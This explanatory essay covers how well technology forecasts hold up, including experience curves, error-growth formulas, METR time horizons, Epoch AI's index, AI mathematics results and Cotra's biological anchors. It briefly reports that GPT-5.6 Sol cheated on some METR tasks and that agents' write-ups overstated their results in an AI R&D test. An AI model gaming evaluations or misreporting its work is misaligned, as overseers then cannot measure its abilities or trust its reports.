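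If every factory shut for five years, Moore's law would have the cost keep falling, while Wright's law would have it stay the same.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They did about equally well because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. If the total number of units made grows as e^(*gt*), Wright's law has cost fall as e^(−*bgt*), which is Moore's law with *a* = *bg*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that when one rule makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction. It is therefore hard to tell from these data whether costs fall because time passes or because people make more units, which matters to anyone hoping to speed up a technology by buying more of it.

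The economist William Nordhaus's rule, which combined the two, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining rules.

The errors also grew with time. Nagy and colleagues applied Moore's law to solar prices up to 2009 and forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so ten more years increased the expected error from a factor of two to a factor of about five.

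### Why the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + shock

where *y* is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change, and the shocks are random with standard deviation *K*. In this model a shock has a lasting effect. If a shortage pushes the price up by 20 percent, the next forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't assume a return to the old line.

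To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest price and continue at the average rate of the last *m* yearly changes. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- Each future year brings another shock with variance *K*². Over τ years, independent shocks add up to a variance of τ*K*².
- The estimated drift is an average of *m* noisy changes, so it has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², giving τ²*K*²/*m*.

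The future shocks are independent of the past ones that distorted the estimate, so the variances add:

variance of the error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The two parts of the uncertainty are equal when a forecaster predicts as many years ahead as there are years of data. In longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the trend's true slope.

Solar modules make a good example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is

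0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 per watt

and the variance of the error is

0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.0225 × 25.8 ≈ 0.58

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.76. Since *y* is a logarithm, a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the price by e^0.76, or about 2.1. The price should therefore have about a two-thirds chance of being between 7 and 32 cents. With data on only five yearly changes, the number in brackets would be 74.8 instead of 25.8, so the variance would be almost three times as large.

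Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts, each using five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks aren't independent, and a bad year tends to follow another bad year. When they corrected for this, the model matched the errors well, although real progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest ranges.

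For solar, the correction raises the standard deviation from 0.76 to about 1.03, and the two-thirds range becomes 5 to 42 cents. It also raises the chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from about 1 percent to 5 percent. At a drift of 0.10 a year, an error of 1.03 equals about ten years of progress. So even with 33 years of data on a fast-improving technology, a forecast of when the price would reach 15 cents could easily be off by a decade.

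A steep trend isn't necessarily a safe one, either. Across the technologies in the sample, those that improved faster also had larger shocks.

### Scoring forecasts that people published

Most published forecasts don't come from a formula, so researchers have to score them by hand. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only method and time span made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

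They counted a forecast as a success if the event came no earlier or later than the predicted date by more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The rule is generous to long-range forecasts because it allows them a larger error in years. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction of full molecular nanotechnology in about 2025 would succeed even if the technology arrived as late as 2031. Even so, only 14 percent of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded.

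*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a far higher figure for forecasts that looked even further ahead. Ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 statements about 2020, drawn from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. The figure in Albright's earlier *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) falls between these two.

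| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 in all | Up to 10 | Event within 30 percent of the time span | 38–39 percent |
| The same | | 11 or more | The same | 14 percent |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Up to 33 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50 percent |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–29 | Technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76 percent |

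The gap between 14 and 76 percent is partly due to the studies' different criteria for success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if it existed by 2020, at least as a tested prototype, even if it had arrived in 2001. Fye and colleagues also required the date to be about right. They found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Most of the APM forecasts that gave dates relied on expert judgement, the weaker method for timing.

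How scorers treat vague wording also affects the score. Kott and Perconti left out statements such as "growing role of information", which nobody could have scored. They also removed caveats, so a forecast that a weapon might exist if research went well became a flat prediction that it would. They didn't count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku a score of 3 percent but couldn't score the writer John Naisbitt, whose predictions were too vague.

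Two larger studies followed the one by Fye and colleagues. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a 2012 extension for the US Department of Defense extracted 2,279 forecasts and verified 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again the most accurate. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), commissioned by Open Philanthropy, covered forecasts for at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. It extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, used a standard dictionary to interpret vague terms, and analysed the 423 that could be verified and weren't outliers. Trend methods beat expert opinion, but forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. This may be partly because the scoring rule gives a 30-year forecast a window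 18 years wide.

Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. When dated APM forecasts were wrong, they were almost always too early. But Mullins measured this error as the gap between the predicted date and the actual date of the event. An event that still hasn't happened has no such gap, so a study like this would leave out missed APM forecasts when comparing early and late errors.

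Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, was disappointed by how little such work can teach. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he points out that the forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed 50 percent confidence, which would be a good result, or 90 percent. It is also hard to know how difficult the forecasts were, and he wasn't convinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used for comparison.

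Muehlhauser also objects that these studies can't show what caused the differences in accuracy. Nobody assigned the methods at random. Forecasters use numerical trends where they have data, and they tend to have data on things that already exist and change fairly steadily. Trend methods may have done better because forecasters used them on easier subjects. The results therefore don't show that someone in 1990 could have beaten the experts on APM by extrapolating a trend.

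The differences between subjects support the same conclusion. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy score was 0.87 for sensing, computing and communications but 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright found that about 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communications were right, and suggested that steady trends in capability and cost were already visible by then. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* links MIT Technology Review's poor record of predicting breakthroughs to its likely emphasis on new science, and suggests watching components that have improved steadily for decades, such as computer chips. APM is a physical technology that still depends on new science, so forecasters had reason to expect it to be hard to forecast.

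### How often trends jump

Extrapolating even a long, steady trend can fail if a technology suddenly jumps ahead. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps to learn whether AI might jump too. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years' worth of progress in 5, a 95-year discontinuity.

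| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
| Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10–25 years |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 years |
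| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Playing strength | No jump over 10 years |

Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 large ones of more than a century. Many of the 88 were in trends so irregular that it was unclear whether the new point departed from the trend. Only 14 of the large jumps clearly broke with a well-formed trend, and ten events produced them. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one of these 14 jumps.

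These figures are too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They started from about ninety suggested cases, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a separate count and found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8 percent of the 50 technologies.

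Large, clear jumps were rare, averaging about 0.001 per trend per year, or roughly a 2 percent chance over a 20-year forecast. For a forecaster with a good trend line, ordinary error in the slope is probably a bigger concern than a jump.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. The choice of measure matters too. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

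A nanofactory might one day appear in a survey like this, perhaps as a jump in how quickly a factory can make its own weight in products. The earlier trend in that measure would not help predict when the jump would happen. Similarly, someone who extended the trend in chemical explosives would have predicted that explosives would reach the power of a nuclear bomb thousands of years later than they did.

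### Technologies without a price

The hindcasts cover only technologies that succeeded well enough to leave a record. To enter the database of Nagy and colleagues, a technology needed at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures, which an invention that never left the laboratory wouldn't have. Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 of their 66 technologies because they hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. When the first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, nobody could have known that nuclear electricity would fail this test, and for decades forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The error formula is therefore too optimistic for a new technology that might turn out like nuclear power.

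Forecasters can sometimes use a trend to predict when an event will happen. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and never got cheaper. If solar prices kept falling at their usual rate, the two would cost the same after about 11 years, in 2024. This method works because the event is defined by price, and past prices are known. The first nanofactory doesn't correspond to a known value of anything laboratories have been recording, and there is no price trend to extend because nobody has sold its products.

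It is hard to construct a substitute from the laboratory results. A count of atoms would show progress going backwards, since IBM's letters of 1989 contained 35 xenon atoms and the X that CBN Nano Technologies made in 2026 contained 18 carbon atoms. Nagy and colleagues also required each series to keep the same unit throughout, and an atom slid across cold metal isn't the same unit as an atom bonded into a structure. Success rates can't rise above 100 percent, and a tool that works every time may still be nowhere near building a copy of itself.

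Some forecasters of molecular manufacturing used the trend in computer chips because they had no measure of molecular manufacturing itself. Hindcasts could have tested the chip trend, but not the assumption that chipmakers would need molecular manufacturing to continue it. AI forecasters at least have a measure of AI itself, METR's time horizon.

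## Measured trends in AI capability and what they predict

To measure a time horizon, METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For two times, this is the square root of their product, so one very slow attempt has less effect than in an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

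AI agents then attempt the same tasks. In the original study each agent tried each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR now uses six runs. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. *H* is the 50 percent time horizon, because when *t* equals *H* the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half.

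OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it had an estimated 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person that long. Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) takes both figures from METR's report. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope, β, of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have about a 26 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

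The 50 percent is an average across two-hour tasks, some of which a model completes much more reliably than others. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. Running it again would therefore turn only some of its failures into successes. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

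### From fifty minutes to the top of the scale

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and estimates that the measure has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

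| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95 percent interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring |

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. With these, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, almost the same as before. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165.3 days on the old tasks to 130.8 days (4.3 months) on the new ones. This drop of about a fifth was largely due to the change in tasks.

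The new set was soon too easy as well. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so an agent's score at that length depends on only a few tasks, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that this estimate was extremely noisy, as Understanding AI reports. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A month later it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, although the results looked roughly on trend (METR 2026).

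GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, which made its time horizon hard to measure. METR estimated about 11 hours when it counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

METR's latest update adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

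### Epoch AI's composite index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. A model that does well on a hard benchmark gets a higher ability estimate than one that does equally well on an easy benchmark. When models have nearly perfect scores on an old test, Epoch AI can add a harder one and keep the same scale, if some models have taken both. The disadvantage is that a gain of ten points on the index doesn't correspond to anything in particular that a model can now do, whereas a horizon of four hours describes a kind of task.

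The index is most useful for comparing rates of progress. Anthropic keeps an internal version, which METR examined for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On this version, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

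Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would imply a much larger increase in the work researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supposes that half of past progress came from more computing power for training and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If the pace of improvement in methods grows with the square root of the work researchers get done, because experiments also need computing power, that work has to increase ninefold. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times.

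METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much difference a newer model can make. Participants spent eight hours trying to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result comes from a pilot with a single task, and it compares one AI with another, so the speed-up over working without AI could be much larger.

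### A month of work, or ten

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a target is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*\* ÷ *H*₀)

where *d* is the doubling time, *H*₀ is the horizon now, *H*\* is the target, and the logarithm counts the doublings between them. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the top of the range in which METR trusted its older tasks, the horizon has to grow 10.4 times, which takes 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months at four months per doubling and 24 months at seven.

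The 16-hour starting value is already out of date. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a reconstruction that converts scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. In that reconstruction, the best models had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success on 1 September 2026, whereas the 16-hour figure was for 50 percent success. Starting from 26.7 hours, agents would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time by about July 2027 at the faster rate, or March 2028 at the slower one.

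| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 167 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 16 hours | 1,670 hours | 6.7 | 27 months | 47 months |
| 26.7 hours, at 80 percent | 167 hours | 2.6 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 26.7 hours, at 80 percent | 1,670 hours | 6.0 | 24 months | 42 months |

A target ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. In the first example, this nearly doubles the wait. So two forecasters could accept all of METR's measurements and still differ by one or two years because one thinks automated AI research requires AI that can do month-long tasks and the other thinks it requires AI that can do ten-month tasks. Which of them is right can't be determined from the trend. No task length may be enough if research depends on abilities that the tasks don't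 test.

The forecast also depends on the starting value. If scores double every four months, reaching a target of 167 hours would take more than 15 months from GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest score and 5 months from its middle score. Its highest score is already above the target.

The doubling time may also change. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the wait for 1,670 hours falls from 27 months to 20. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, which is a reason not to trust such a curve far ahead. METR uses a constant doubling time because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has seen no slowdown to justify a curve that levels off.

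### How the 2025 trend lines did

Forecasters in 2025 had two plausible doubling times to choose from. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR gave seven months as the long-run figure but said that it might have fallen to four in 2024. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 135 days for 2025 so far and about 210 historically. Extending each of these to February 2026 gives the following horizons:

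| Starting point | Doubling time | Horizon implied for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 minutes | 7 months | 2.7 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 minutes | 4 months | 6.7 hours |
| GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes | 210 days | 4.2 hours |
| GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes | 135 days | 5.8 hours |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 that month was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two slower trends fall below that interval, and the two faster ones fall inside it, near the bottom. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the long-run average was clearly a less accurate predictor than the recent rate.

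Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. According to a commenter on tdo's post, the curve put the 80 percent horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. That was almost certainly too high. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes in August. At the turn of the year the longest 50 percent horizon was only about 5 hours, and the 80 percent horizon is usually several times shorter.

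In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for a faster recent pace and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours with ten months left in the year. Nobody can score the forecast properly with the tasks METR was using at the time, because their results become unreliable below 24 hours.

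Over periods of about a year, then, extrapolation predicted the horizon to within a factor of two to five. This is respectable for something growing so quickly, and far better than the record of dated APM forecasts. But it only tests whether earlier values of the horizon predict later ones. Mathematics provides the best test so far of whether the horizon predicts anything more important.

### From olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis

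In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with internal Claude models. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and knows of no precedent in the history of science.

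The olympiad result was a sign that AI was getting much better at proofs, but it gave little indication of how soon further advances would follow. Contestants have nine hours for six problems, which is an hour and a half each. If the length of problem that AI could solve had doubled every seven months from there, it would have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached 24 hours. Neither would be enough time for a competent mathematician to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

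Human time is a poor measure of an open problem, because METR gets the length of a task from people who finish it, and nobody had solved these problems. Competition scores also have a ceiling, so a model with a gold medal might be just good enough for the olympiad or far beyond it. Epoch AI tried to remove the ceiling with a benchmark of meaningful unsolved problems, which it discussed with the mathematician Daniel Litt in an earlier interview. Litt thought AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time, very good in some areas and poor in others.

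Closer signs appeared only a few months before 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 results from across most of mathematics. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to questions posed by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of short, self-contained problems. A cautious reader could have concluded that AI was suited to that kind of problem. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the few days after the release. Tim Santens described one of the theorems as "a result that I thought was complete science fiction", and Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. Specialists were evidently not expecting these results, though volunteered first reactions may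 exaggerate the general surprise.

OpenAI's low success rate helps explain why a 50 percent horizon would have missed its mathematical results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent. Of these results, 63 percent are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. By METR's usual standard, a model that succeeds 9 percent of the time can't do the task. But a low success rate hardly matters in mathematics, because proofs can be checked and failures discarded. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole batch cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

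In mathematics, progress on easy problems led to an extraordinary result sooner than most people expected. An olympiad solution and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis differ vastly in difficulty, but both are proofs, and the same kind of training makes AI better at both. By contrast, in atomically precise manufacturing, moving xenon atoms and running a nanofactory are different activities.

### Inventing a training method

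AI research is a more important test than mathematics for anyone forecasting superintelligence, because AI that improves AI could speed up everything else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI directly tested one part of AI research. In the test, a model must invent a training technique that works as well as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The technique it must match, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. The AI agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

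The best attempt by a recent frontier model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups overstated the results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) calls this early evidence that AI cannot yet do so.

This is one technique from one paper, and the standard was high because researchers publish the training methods that work. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched this one either. Still, Owen and Bye reported this weak result only three days after OpenAI released its 372 results in mathematics. An agent inventing a training method has to decide which experiments to spend money on and judge from noisy results whether an idea is working, with no proof checker to reject its mistakes.

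METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is progress too, but it is much harder to chart, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

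### Messy work, reliability and the choice of tasks

Critics of the time horizon have long said that its tasks are too clean, because a computer can score them, the instructions are complete, and nobody has to talk to a colleague. METR's original study rated its tasks for messiness. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result.

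METR largely accepts the point about level. It says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. In March 2026 METR reported that many code changes that pass the popular benchmark SWE-bench would not be merged into the real projects. Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the organisation's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research, and the leading models scored 65 percent on average. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top Epoch AI's index, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither met the standard for an employee.

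A related complaint concerns reliability. A contribution to the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that 50 percent success is transformative when a person checks the output but a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer, where the system needs between 95 and 99.9 percent. On the fitted curve, GPT-5's task length falls from 137 minutes at 50 percent success to about 4 minutes at 95 percent and half a minute at 99 percent. The last two figures are only inferred from the curve, because METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

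METR replies that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow the same trend. If so, requiring higher reliability delays the forecast by a fixed amount. Going from 4 minutes to 137 minutes takes about five doublings, or about 21 months at the faster rate. A company that needs 95 percent reliability would then get each ability about two years after the headline figure reached it.

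The choice of benchmark affects the length of the measured time horizon much more than its growth rate. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses unusual machine-learning problems, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, compared with METR's 12, but its doubling time is five months, close to METR's. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error in those times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would move a forecast by about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent in the reanalysis.

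Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length above that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best horizon still went from 50 minutes to about 5 hours in nine months of 2025, faster than the long-run trend, even though some of the earlier growth had been easier, which might have been a reason to expect a slowdown.

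Companies' own records pose the most serious challenge to the rate. Ramez Naam compared horizons derived from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' actual work. For the same models at 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong basis for the comparison and that some workplace tasks may be impossible for anyone. If both kinds of horizon double equally fast, a gap of 33 to 41 times means that real work trails the benchmarks by about 20 months. But Naam found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is a short record, but if the difference persists, forecasts of real work based on METR's trend will be too early by a growing amount.

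## Scenarios, surveys and expert judgement on AI timing

To predict when superintelligence will arrive from a trend in AI ability, a forecaster must also decide how much ability is enough. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that threshold from biology. She wanted to predict the arrival of "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that would raise annual world economic growth from 2 or 3 percent to 20 or 30 percent.

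### Cotra's biological anchors

Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Nobody knew how many operations training transformative AI would take, so Cotra used several comparisons with nature, which she called anchors. One started from the computing power of a human brain, and another added up the computation in animals' brains over the whole of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, reserved 10 percent of the total weight for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

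She then estimated how quickly AI companies would get there. What matters is *effective computing*, the amount of computing that companies can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. In simplified form, the wait is

years = log(computing needed ÷ computing available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The full model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

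Much of Cotra's model has held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that AI did improve mainly through bigger data centres, and that Cotra was close on spending and chip prices. Her big mistake was to expect algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's later data put the rate at 200 percent. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match an old program halved every 16 months. She assumed progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the old image test was easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

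Including some smaller errors in the same direction, the forecast had effective computing growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computing available in 2020, the wait is about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. A requirement ten times larger adds only 1.8 years at the slower rate or 1 year at the faster one. An error in the growth rate therefore matters more than a fairly large error in the requirement, which helps explain why the stranger anchors did little harm. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the dates.

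John Crox put the newer growth rates into researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten describes this as encouraging, because correcting one or two numbers gives a date that fits current opinion. But current opinion could also be wrong, so matching it isn't really a test of the model. Cotra's original forecast hasn't failed either, since it gave even odds by 2052 and the world economy is not yet growing at 20 percent a year. However, few forecasters still find 2052 a sensible median date, and Cotra had moved hers to 2040 by 2022.

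### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the method's best-known critic, rejected it from the start. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that the date of AGI depends on the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but the second is hard to measure and they know almost nothing about the third.

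Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would match people in about 2010. Moravec had estimated that a human brain does about 10 trillion operations a second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by then. They reached it in 2008, but AI with human abilities didn't follow. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive once computers have 20 watts of power. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to help, and Yudkowsky expected that they also use computation too differently.

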